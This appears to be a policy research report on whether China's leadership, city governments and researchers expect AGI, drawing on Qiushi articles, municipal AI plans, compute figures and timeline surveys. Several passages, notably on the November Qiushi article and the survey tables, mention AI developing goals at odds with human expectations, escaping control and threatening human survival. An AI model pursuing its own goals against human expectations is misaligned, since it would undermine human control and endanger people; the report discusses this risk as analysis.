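Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the change in tone to the progress of Chinese models. She told DigiChina that Chinese decision makers had treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that these models are approaching the frontier, she said, Beijing needs to show that it shares other countries' concerns if it wants to lead on governance. This explanation doesn't require leaders to expect AGI, only to think more highly of what Chinese companies can build. CISS, a security think tank at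 Tsinghua University, says a consensus is emerging in both countries on talking openly about preparing for AGI, but its Chinese examples are the company heads Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie, not political leaders.

### Washington's "super intelligence"

The US and China agreed to hold talks on AI after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to The Wire China, American media reported three topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. The two countries could discuss all three without either believing in AGI.

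In September the two governments gave the talks different names. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that it "respects" Trump's switch to the new term and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The reply was polite but committed China to nothing, and China's leaders did not use the occasion to say that they expected superintelligence.

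Trump's use of "super intelligence" shows how little such terms can reveal about what a government expects. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The US government had adopted the term before deciding what it meant, and the Politburo could have done something similar in April 2023.

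The scholar Jiang Yuhao, writing in a Chinese policy journal, objected that a new name would not solve AI's economic problems. He argued that spending on AI had produced few gains outside the technology sector, and that current models could handle only explicit, repetitive tasks that people can write down as rules. His point about spending is a serious argument for patience, but his description of the models was already out of date when he wrote, since they had reached gold-medal scores on olympiad problems that are neither repetitive nor easy to reduce to rules.

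Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wanted democracies to keep a large lead over autocracies so that the democracies could develop AI more slowly. The foreign ministry responded to him much less politely, saying that "narratives of threat" only disrupted global governance. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that China's government sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. That same month, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI that did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*.

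Beijing's refusal to slow down is poor evidence of whether it expects AGI soon. It would see no need for a pause if it thought AGI was decades away, but it would also refuse one if it thought AGI was close and feared losing the race, particularly if the proposal came from someone who wanted to keep China behind.

### The article in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, an article in *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slower AI development.

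Some Chinese readers prefer to translate 智能爆发 more loosely as "intelligence burst". 爆发 (*baofa*) can describe a volcanic eruption, the outbreak of a war or the sudden growth of an industry, while the usual word for a bomb going off is 爆炸 (*baozha*). In his June essay, Yang used 爆发 for the boom in deep learning, which was not an intelligence explosion in the technical sense. The term 智能爆发 alone might therefore mean only that AI is improving very fast.

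The rest of the warning is about machines forming their own goals and endangering the human species, which supports the stronger translation. Western writers associate these dangers with an intelligence explosion, and a boom in useful software would not cause them. Chinese lab leaders were also openly discussing recursive self-improvement by then. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". "Intelligence explosion" is therefore a fair translation, although the phrase does not show that the writer expected self-improvement to be the cause.

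The warning's authority depends partly on who signed it. *Qiushi* prints Xi's speeches, which are as authoritative as anything in Chinese politics, but it also prints articles by officials such as Yu and by joint teams of its own editors and outside researchers. If a scholar signed the November article, its publication shows that the editors consider talk of extinction acceptable. An article signed by the journal's editorial department would be more authoritative, but ministries still wouldn't be required to follow it.

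For now it is safer to treat the warning as the journal's view. jacquesthibs accepts that some people may read it that way and not as a shift in policy. Xi has spoken of loss of control, but the analysts who studied his July speech reported no reference to human survival. Officials would probably repeat the phrase "intelligence explosion" if it became policy. The industry ministry, for instance, quoted Xi's 2019 study session remarks on blockchain in its guidance on the subject two years later. If the phrase appears in a Politburo summary or a State Council document, there will be much stronger evidence that the top leadership's view has changed.

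The article is also weaker evidence about timelines than about risk. It describes what AI could do in an intelligence explosion, but a person can take that possibility seriously and still think it remote. Four months earlier, the day before Xi's July speech, *Qiushi* published an essay that treated human control mainly as a matter of preserving people's judgement and power. Arcesati contrasted that view with Western fears about superintelligence, which *Qiushi* has now printed too. Opinion inside the Party may have shifted, or the editors may be willing to print more than one view.

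The article's timing could be connected with the summit, since an editor who knew that guardrails were on the agenda might have wanted to prepare Party members for an agreement. On 20 November, the day after the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, and that superintelligence "may be too super". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The official Chinese account is brief and adds little. None of the measures described in public depends on AGI, because a government has good reason to keep people in charge of weapons even if the software can only recognise targets.

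### The rival readings

Analysts have drawn different conclusions about Beijing's intentions from much the same evidence.

| Reading | Main support | What is harder to explain |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's Skeptic, early 2025: leaders want useful AI and are not racing to AGI | Stress on applications; small, scattered projects | The stronger use of *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2026 |
| ChinaTalk's Believer, early 2025: leaders are racing to AGI | The Politburo's 2023 wording; Gao Wen; large sums for chips | No central project; Xi's silence about AGI in April 2025 |
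| Jamestown Foundation, October 2025: AGI is the long-term goal of a strategy that also includes diffusion | Support for frontier research; the later clause in the Five-Year Plan | The clause has no target or date |
| The Wire China: China follows long-term development goals and is not racing | The AI+ policy; steady official language since 2018 | Xi's and *Qiushi*'s warnings in 2026 |

The Jamestown Foundation and The Wire China disagree less than their headlines suggest, because a state can have AGI as a distant goal without hurrying to reach it. Jamestown's case looks better than it did in October 2025, now that the Five-Year Plan, five months later, has included a clause on general AI. But "central" is too strong a word for a goal that the plan covers in one clause, with no numbers.

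ChinaTalk's Skeptic probably relied too heavily on the mundane meaning of the Chinese term for AGI, or at least that argument no longer works for documents written in 2026. The Skeptic also found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and that conclusion has held up better. Xi's question about thinking machines and *Qiushi*'s warning about an intelligence explosion show that the subject has reached the top of the Party, but neither included a forecast.

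### What a race would look like

If Xi expected AGI within a few years and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, he would have good reason to concentrate chips and researchers in one place. ChinaTalk said in early 2025 that it would reconsider its verdict if it saw such centralisation along with a change of tone in public statements. The tone has since changed somewhat, though more about risk than about AGI.

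There is less sign of centralisation. By one estimate China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but the chips went to many smaller centres. The state's earlier AI "megaproject" cost about $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects. A third round of the national semiconductor fund was much larger, at $47 billion, but China would want its own chips for economic and military reasons even if it had no interest in AGI. Xi has spoken in general terms of repeating "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite, without applying the idea to AGI.

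The state has moved closer to the leading labs since then. The national AI fund invested in DeepSeek in 2026, and officials were reportedly planning data centres at a national level. But this is far from a Manhattan Project, because the fund was only one of several investors and left Liang in charge.

The state's treatment of chatbots also suggests that it was not in a great hurry, at least at first. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and grant a licence before it could release the product to everyone. This shows that the leadership was willing to delay the use of AI to keep political control. It is weaker evidence of what leaders thought about AGI, because the licence concerned public release and Baidu could keep training better models while it waited.

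In Shanghai, Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI. A government that saw frontier models as the key to a decisive advantage would probably also stop companies from giving them away. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that open models offer a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, which is a strategy for winning customers over many years. Media reports in 2026 suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some models. Such restrictions wouldn't necessarily show that officials expect AGI, because they might be worried about technology leaks or dangerous misuse instead.

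China could be running a secret project. Outsiders would not see its budget, its goals or the Politburo's discussions of it, and a few hundred researchers using part of an existing data centre could also escape notice. But it would be difficult to hide hundreds of thousands of chips, the power stations that supply them or the absence of well-known scientists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. Chinese labs, in contrast, are still publishing their research and releasing their best models.

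The missing evidence counts more against the idea that China's leaders are racing for a decisive advantage than against the idea that they expect AGI. Liang thinks that AGI is near but will arrive gradually and that followers will keep up. If the Politburo agreed with him, it could leave the research to companies, push for Chinese chips and spread AI through the economy, which is roughly what it does now. The American government has not built a national AGI project either, because private companies are already spending enormous sums to build AGI. Chinese leaders may have decided that their own companies can do the same with some help, whatever they think the result will be.

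## Do the city programmes for general AI aim at AGI?

The central leadership has left most of the work on *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("general AI") to companies, ministries and local governments. Cities have used the term for computing centres, grants and business competitions, so their documents show what officials will pay for under that name. Most of this support goes to large models and the industries that use them. The city of Beijing also funds scientists who want to build human-level machines, and began doing so before the Politburo took up the term.

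### Beijing's 21 clauses

According to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development*, Beijing issued its measures to promote general AI on 23 May 2023, about a month after the Politburo meeting. The English version from Beijing Municipal Government (2023) has 21 clauses and doesn't mention any sums of money.

Clauses 1 to 3 are about compute. The city planned two public computing centres and one platform to manage capacity from several cloud companies. Heide notes that officials called the need for compute "urgent". They wanted Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre to pool and subsidise capacity for the city's model developers, with more to come from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Clauses 4 to 6 cover data, including Chinese text for training and a platform where specialists can help label it. Clauses 7 to 10 promise support for large-model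 algorithms, data-cleaning tools, public tests of models, and software that runs on AI chips.

A company trying to reach AGI by scaling would want everything in these ten clauses, but so would one that only wanted to sell a good chatbot.

In clauses 12 to 17, the city wanted "AGI technologies" used in government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, self-driving cars and city management. In finance, the uses were risk control, investment advice and customer support. Banks can't use human-level AI for these tasks because nobody has built it, so the term that the city's translators rendered as "AGI" must mean the large models of 2023 in these clauses.

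In Clause 11, by contrast, the city promised to develop basic theory for general AI and to explore general agents, brain-inspired AI and embodied AI (AI with a robot body or something similar). A new theory of intelligence would be of no use to a bank, so "AGI" is the more natural translation here. Beijing's officials seem to have used "general AI" in two senses in the same document.

The last four clauses deal with supervision. The city offered to help developers complete security assessments and algorithm registration, and asked for training in research ethics and better protection of personal data. Heide also found an interest in "intent alignment", which is part of safety research at companies building leading models. But intent alignment also makes a chatbot follow instructions, so a city that only wanted useful products would have reason to ask for it. None of the four clauses is about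 AI escaping human control. The companion plan, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), does provide for experts to review the ethics of high-risk research.

The Jamestown Foundation calls the measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. That description fits clause 11 but fits the other twenty clauses poorly.

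Beijing also had much of the policy before it used the label "general AI". In February 2023 the city promised to support leading companies in building models to match ChatGPT, according to China Daily's *北京:支持头部企业打造对标ChatGPT的大模型* (2023). The consultation draft of the companion plan, Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, lists the problems officials wanted to solve as weak original research, dependence on others for key technologies, a shortage of senior talent and fragmented commercial uses. Someone could want to solve all of these industry problems without having an opinion about AGI.

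### How the programme changed

Beijing's next plan, the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024), dropped general AI from its title. It was meant to carry out the 2023 measures, among other policies. By the end of 2025 the city wanted three to five advanced foundation models, 100 good industry models and 1,000 successful cases of their use, according to Wang (2026). Beijing could meet all three targets without any model becoming more general.

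The city returned to AGI in its plan for embodied AI. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）* opens by calling embodied AI an important technical path to achieving general AI. General AI here must mean something that does not exist yet, and so something other than the chatbots already on sale. But most of the numerical targets for 2027 are industrial: at least 50 core companies, 50 products in mass production, 100 large-scale industrial uses and more than 10,000 robots. The city also wants major breakthroughs in the systems that serve as a robot's "brain" and "cerebellum", but its only numerical target close to research on intelligence is a dataset of some ten million entries recording how robots sense and act.

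In their note on the draft, *关于《北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）（征求意见稿）》的起草说明*, officials justified the plan by saying that China could lead in embodied AI because it has the supply chains and many places to use robots, and that robots might change how Chinese manufacturing works. They also warned that much systematic research was still needed before intelligence would "emerge" in such machines. Mentioning AGI makes the plan sound more important, but the case for the plan would be almost as strong without it.

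Beijing's most recent plans are mainly about the size of the industry and the spread of its products. In January 2026 the city announced nine initiatives and a goal of more than 1 trillion yuan for its core AI industry within two years, according to Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026). China Daily reported that the core industry produced 350 billion yuan in 2024. In March the city set a target of 550 billion for 2026. If all three figures measure the same thing, the industry would have to grow by about 80 per cent in 2027 to reach a trillion on time. Officials may be counting different things, or they may have chosen the trillion because it is a round number.

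In late January Lin Jianhua, a deputy director of Beijing's planning commission, said that applications should drive the development of AI, according to GMT8 Press' *Lin Jianhua, Deputy Director of the Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission* (2026). The city followed in the summer with a plan for using AI in scientific research. Its 18 tasks include laboratories that run themselves and agents that help scientists, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026). These are more ambitious than customer service, but they are still applications, and they don't require AI that matches a scientist at everything.

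Beijing's city government also reports its results in industrial terms. The city had 159 registered large models by autumn 2025, nearly a third of the national total, and more than 2,400 AI companies. Its AI companies raised over 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026).

Zhipu and Moonshot are both based in Beijing, and their leaders want to build AGI. When the city subsidises their compute, it helps pay for an attempt at AGI, whatever its officials believe. The programme could therefore do more to advance AGI than they intend.

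### Shanghai, Shenzhen and the provinces

Shanghai used "large models" and "general AI" almost interchangeably. Five city agencies issued *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）* on 20 October 2023. The title follows the pattern of Beijing's, "several measures to promote the innovative development of" something, but has "large models" in place of "general AI". In their covering notice, the agencies said they wanted to develop large models and create an "innovation ecosystem" for general AI, which was the Politburo's phrase. The first measure was a support scheme for large models, including help to bring innovative companies to the city.

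Shanghai's later programmes are broader. In April 2025 the city invited teams to compete for projects in "new-generation AGI" (the Jamestown Foundation's translation) in five fields: embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. The city also pays up to 80 per cent of some companies' training costs, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. These subsidies support model training for any purpose.

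Shenzhen's main strength is hardware. American Affairs counts more than 57,000 robotics-related enterprises there and 34 listed robotics companies. Shenzhen also issues compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting processors. In cities that offer these vouchers, they typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost, and a standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000. That could help a start-up adapt an existing model, but it would pay for very little of a frontier training run.

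Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, was one of several that announced a general AI initiative after the Politburo meeting. By June 2024 it had issued *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries* (2024), which also covers AI chips, smart sensors, industrial design software and Chinese-language datasets. The city of Beijing published its AI+ plan a month later. Both governments dropped general AI from the titles of their plans soon after the premier's annual report that spring, which featured the central government's new slogan, AI+.

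Subsidies in Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, show more clearly what a city values. Hangzhou pays 1 million yuan to a company that makes a model open source, and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. Beijing's voucher scheme refunds 40 per cent of the cost of Chinese-made compute and 30 per cent for foreign compute. A city in a hurry to reach AGI would want its companies to use the best processors they could get, wherever they were made. Favouring Chinese ones makes sense if Beijing wants to build up a chip industry or expects export controls to get tighter.

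### What the national programmes amount to

The national programmes sound larger, but their totals look modest when divided by the number of years or by the size of a single cluster.

| Programme | Announced | Per cluster or per year | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry's projects for general AI | Data centres with 1,024 GPUs by 2025 | 1,024 GPUs | About 100,000 GPUs in a leading cluster |
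| Bank of China's AI plan, January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan over five years | 200 billion yuan, or $28 billion | $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project |

By ChinaTalk's figures, one of the American clusters had as many GPUs as 98 of the ministry's clusters combined. The gap has probably widened since, because CAICT wrote in January 2026 that competition in AI computing had reached the gigawatt scale. If each GPU needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a cluster of 1,024 needs roughly 1.5 megawatts, and a one-gigawatt site could power about 650 of them.

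The ministry put general AI in the same funding round as the metaverse, and its officials could have regarded 1,024 GPUs as a serious attempt at AGI only if they thought scaling was unimportant. The projects could still have been useful for research. That many GPUs are enough to test a new method on small models, and someone who expected AGI to come from a better idea might want many teams to have this much compute.

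The Bank of China's plan is harder to judge. At $28 billion a year, it comes to more than a quarter of Stargate's yearly figure, which is a lot for one bank. But the plan includes loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as equity, and the value of an insurance policy on a data centre is not money spent on building it. The money is also meant for other industries, including low-altitude aircraft. ChinaTalk's Believer replies that the bank's chairman named computing centres in the eight national data hubs as a priority, so a good part of the total may go to compute, although the hubs serve every kind of customer.

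The central government also has a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), which invested in DeepSeek this year. American Affairs says provinces usually have to add their own money to get a share of it.

Beijing's own computing capacity is a better measure of what a city can offer. The city added 38,000 petaflops in 2025, bringing its total to 60,000, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. Nvidia's H100, a chip common in American clusters of 2024, runs at about one petaflop in the number format usually used for training. If Beijing counts in the same format, the whole city had the equivalent of about 60,000 H100s at the end of 2025, spread over many owners and sites, which is less than a single American cluster of 100,000 H100s would have had.

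The city of Beijing wants about 200,000 petaflops of computing capacity by 2027, Cao, Yang and He reported in *Beijing targets computing capacity of 200,000 PFLOPs by 2027*. That would be enough for a very large training run if it were in one place and one company could use it all. But the increase is weak evidence of an interest in AGI, because Chongqing, whose headline targets are about revenue and adoption, also plans to increase its AI compute fivefold by 2030.

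### Why cities use the same words

Local officials have strong reasons to repeat what the centre says. According to American Affairs, they win promotion through visible achievements in the centre's chosen sectors during their term of office. Using the centre's term for a project helps superiors recognise it as such an achievement, and also helps when a city applies for national money.

Cities also compete for the central government's approval and publicise the results. According to Huanqiu, the city of Beijing reported in its white paper on AI for 2022 that 37 of its projects had won places in the industry ministry's AI competitions. It said it ranked first in China on this measure, as well as in numbers of companies and research papers.

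Local governments also use general AI events to attract companies. The Jamestown Foundation describes a national competition for uses of general AI, held in Anhui in December 2023, that drew more than 300 teams. Winners could receive provincial subsidies, in some cases worth millions of dollars, if they brought their projects to the province. The same month Ulanqab, a data-centre town in Inner Mongolia, held its own general AI contest for more than 120 companies. Ulanqab has land and electricity to sell, and a contest billed as "general AI" could help it attract customers.

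Beijing's city government also copies central policy quickly. Its general AI measures came about a month after the Politburo's phrase, and its AI+ plan came about a month after the State Council's Opinions. The central government issued its policy on AI agents on 8 May 2026, according to a list of policy documents kept by zh-ai-community, and Beijing issued its own on 23 July. Chongqing's AI plan and Beijing's industrial plan for 2026 to 2030 both repeat the State Council's target of 90 per cent adoption by 2030 in nearly the same words. Beijing has about half of China's most valuable AI start-ups, so if each city had made its own forecast, Beijing would probably have predicted a higher figure or an earlier date.

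This makes the label poor evidence of belief. Suppose 90 per cent of city governments that expected AGI would use the term after the Politburo did, and 80 per cent of those that had never thought about AGI would use it too. Someone who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a particular city expected AGI should raise that to only 22 per cent after seeing the term in its plan. These numbers are invented, but any two percentages this close together would give much the same result.

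Some choices are more revealing because officials made them before there was a central phrase to copy. Beijing backed BIGAI, Zhu Songchun's institute, in 2020, almost three years before the Politburo used the term "general AI". At the national level, the draft guide to the state's main AI research programme for 2022, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022), called for basic theory for "more general" AI that could generalise, cooperate and evolve. "More general" describes a direction rather than human-level ability, but ChatGPT did not exist yet, so the wording was not a response to the fashion for chatbots.

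### Paying for other routes

ChinaTalk's Believer pointed out that local governments were discussing routes beyond language models, including brain-inspired AI and models that reason about causes. This is the best evidence that some officials mean AGI, because a city that only wanted more hospitals and factories to use AI could buy existing models and would not need to explore other routes.

BIGAI and Peking University set up a national key laboratory for general AI in 2023, and the Ministry of Education supported a training programme that Zhu had started, according to the institute's brochure. The city's annual work report for 2024 mentioned TongTong, the institute's simulated child. Peking University says the laboratory works on unified theories, cognitive architectures, and operating systems and programming languages for AGI. There is no obvious commercial reason to fund an operating system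 for AGI, since nobody has built AGI.

Haidian, the Beijing district with the most universities and AI companies, has even suggested a budget. In a consultation draft for its Zhongguancun Science City, officials proposed up to 300 million yuan a year for disruptive technologies, such as new architectures for large models and brain-inspired AI, and the same maximum for compute subsidies. On paper, the district was willing to spend as much on unproven ideas as on helping companies with existing ones, which is more than one would expect from a policy aimed at applications.

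The amounts are small, though. The 300 million yuan is about $43 million, enough for ten projects at the maximum grant of 30 million. It is also only an upper limit in a draft, so the district might spend much less. Elsewhere in the city, Beijing's eastern sub-centre focused mainly on users, offering compute vouchers of up to 500,000 yuan per company a year to make it cheaper for ordinary businesses to apply large models.

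Cities also have reasons unrelated to AGI to fund other routes. A city short of advanced chips has an interest in any method that needs fewer of them, and brain-inspired AI might use much less electricity. World models could be useful in factories and self-driving cars, and Beijing's economic development zone mentioned them in a plan for 2026 and 2027 that was otherwise about industry and city services. Embodied AI suits China's manufacturers so well that cities would probably support it even if their officials thought AGI was impossible.

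These reasons explain the robots better than they explain the key laboratory. The city may also have wanted the prestige of recruiting Zhu from Los Angeles, but a laboratory for computer vision, the field in which he was already famous, could have brought that too. The simplest explanation is that some officials in Beijing and the national ministries think AGI is possible and worth a modest investment.

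### Beijing's own numbers for 2030

Beijing's industrial plan of July 2026 gives some evidence of whether the city expects AGI soon. The city wants to take the lead in "next-generation" AI and build high-performance general-purpose agents. Most of the plan's 16 indicators have targets for 2030. The city expects labour productivity to rise from 473,000 yuan per worker in 2025 to about 580,000 in 2030, or around 4 per cent a year. It wants the digital economy to grow by about 8 per cent a year, compared with 8.7 per cent in 2025.

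If AI could do essentially all cognitive work well before 2030, a city with so many software companies, banks and research institutes would probably see its output per worker rise much faster than that. The officials who chose these numbers apparently planned for a normal five years. They may also have been cautious, since officials gain little from a target they might miss. The people who forecast productivity are also probably not the ones who fund Zhu. But Beijing was bold enough to promise a trillion-yuan AI industry within two years, so its officials could imagine AI growing rapidly without expecting it to transform the rest of the city's economy.

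## What surveys show about Chinese researchers' timelines and risk estimates

Anonymous surveys should be a better guide than city targets to what people in the field believe. Few surveys of people in China have covered AGI, and the main one dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. Most of the AI professionals who answered it thought human-level AI was possible, but hardly any of the senior scientists among them expected it by 2030. International surveys suggest that researchers who studied in Asia expect human-level AI sooner than others do, and are no less likely to think it could end in catastrophe.

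### The 2021 survey in China

Zeng Yi, who researches brain-inspired AI, ran this survey with his colleague Sun Kang. They shared the questionnaire online and through the messaging app WeChat, and collected 1,032 valid responses between 18 May and 14 July 2021. They published the results in 2023 in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. About 14 per cent of respondents were AI scholars and 15 per cent worked in AI development, roughly 300 people in total. Another 27 per cent worked in other natural sciences, 5 per cent in the humanities and social sciences, and 38 per cent in other professions. Results for the whole sample therefore mostly reflect the views of people outside AI.

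Zeng and Sun asked about "strong AI", by which they meant both AGI and superintelligence. They defined AGI as AI that can complete every task humans can and reaches the human level in all respects. More than 76 per cent of the AI scholars and developers thought strong AI was achievable. Doubters in the wider sample said that current technology was inadequate, that the brain was too complex, or that machines could never have consciousness or emotions. About 77 per cent of all participants thought people should develop strong AI.

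When asked for a date, participants chose 2050 most often and "after 2120" second most often. Zeng and Sun also report that 89 per cent chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. This figure counts everyone who picked a date, including people who expected strong AI quite soon. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, a report on a later poll of Chinese students, misread it as meaning that around 90 per cent expected strong AI only after 2120, which would make Chinese experts look far more sceptical than they were.

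Among the AI scholars and developers, 88 per cent picked a date for strong AI. The rest presumably thought it would never arrive. Zeng and Sun found that opinion more often among scientists and engineers than among humanities scholars and people in other professions. More of the AI group seem to have picked a date than said strong AI was achievable, so some may have picked one despite doubting it would happen.

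The best evidence about short timelines comes from a 2021 survey by Zeng and Sun, which included 63 senior scientists who held honours from China's main AI and computing associations or from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zeng and Sun asked them the highest animal level autonomous AI could reach by 2030. About 21 per cent said a fruit fly, 16 per cent a rat and 8 per cent a marmoset. Another 27 per cent thought there would be no autonomous AI by then. Only 5 per cent, or about three people, said it could reach the human level, which is how Zeng and Sun defined AGI. Yet 81 per cent of the same group thought strong AI was achievable eventually.

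### Do Chinese researchers expect AGI earlier or later than others?

Zeng and Sun concluded that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI somewhat later than foreign ones, but the comparison they made doesn't show this. They compared their 89 per cent with a survey by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which, they wrote, 90 per cent of AI scholars gave a date of around 2109. But Walsh had asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a given chance of existing, so 2109 was probably the year by which a typical expert thought the chance would reach 90 per cent, rather than a date that 90 per cent of experts chose. If a hundred researchers were each 90 per cent sure of AGI by 2109, Walsh's method would give 2109, but all of them could still have chosen 2050 on Zeng and Sun's form as the most likely date.

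An international series of surveys suggests the opposite. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 researchers replied, 21 per cent of those contacted. The questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities each respondent gave, then averaged the curves.

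Respondents who had studied in Asia gave, on average, a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The gap between China (28 years, or 2044) and the United States (76 years, or 2092) was slightly larger. Regional differences remained after the researchers allowed for seniority, citations, gender and the form of the question.

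Other answers in the same survey make it hard to say that the Asian group expected AGI early. Some respondents estimated when particular jobs would be automated, and the results varied a lot.

| Years from 2016 until machines can do the job | Studied in Asia | Studied in Europe | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
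| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| All jobs | 104 | 131 | 169 |

If a machine did every task better and more cheaply than people, it could also do AI research. So it makes little sense to expect such a machine in 30 years but an automated AI researcher in 109. The 109-year estimate also implies that any intelligence explosion would start in the 2120s, later than under the European group's estimate.

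The regional gap appeared again in a survey in October 2023, after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals, a response rate of 15 per cent. The whole sample gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. Respondents who had studied in Asia put the 50 per cent date 11 years earlier than all other respondents did.

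The gap seems to have shrunk since 2016, but the drop from 44 years to 11 overstates the change. The older figure compares Asians with North Americans alone, who gave the latest dates, while the newer one also includes Europeans, whose estimates had fallen between the two. Grace and colleagues gave no separate figure for China in 2023. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports 738 respondents for the 2022 survey, but the published regional comparisons don't cover that year, so it is unclear whether the gap was the same.

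The 11-year regional gap is also smaller than the effect of wording. In 2023, half the respondents estimated the chance of HLMI by certain years, and their answers put it 34 years away on average. The other half were asked for the same belief in a different form, the years by which HLMI would reach certain probabilities, and their answers put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues assigned the two versions at random, so wording is unlikely to explain the regional gap. But its effect suggests that many researchers don't have a firm date in mind and work one out when asked.

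### What a first degree reveals

Both surveys grouped people by where they earned their first degree. The 2016 team used this as a proxy for country of origin and warned that many Asian respondents now studied or worked elsewhere. This method would count a Tsinghua graduate at Google in California as Chinese and a DeepSeek engineer with a first degree from Michigan as American. "Asia" also includes India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

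This method is reasonable for studying how upbringing affects beliefs about AI. It is less useful for finding out what people who build AI in China think, because their employers and colleagues probably influence them too. The survey could understate the difference between the two countries if Chinese researchers in America pick up their American colleagues' views, or overstate it if the people who left China were the ones most excited about advanced AI.

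The Chinese sample in 2016 was also small. About 30 per cent of respondents had studied in Asia. If that was also true of the 259 people who answered the HLMI question, about 80 of them had studied in Asia, and fewer in China. A sample of a few dozen is large enough to detect a gap of almost 50 years, but too small to show whether the typical Chinese answer was 28 years or 35.

We can learn little about Chinese companies from either survey. Neither invited engineers who work on products and do not publish at international conferences. In 2023, people in industry were 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84 per cent as likely. Staff at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot could therefore have quite different timelines from the Asian average without this showing in the results.

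### How much danger they see

Estimates of the danger from AI seem to vary even more than the dates, mainly because each survey asked something different.

| Survey | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun, 2021 | AI professionals and others in China | Whether strong AI poses existential risks to humans | 68 per cent said it does |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers who had studied in Asia | The chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power | Median of 10 per cent |
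| Corvino and Li, 2024 | Students at Peking and Tsinghua universities | Whether AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17 per cent agreed |

In the 2021 survey, people outside AI were more likely than AI professionals to see an existential risk. Among the scientists with honours, 72 per cent saw one, but the group was so small that the difference from 68 per cent is only two or three people. When participants described the risks in their own words, they mentioned uncontrollable AI most often, and many also wrote about unemployment and inequality.

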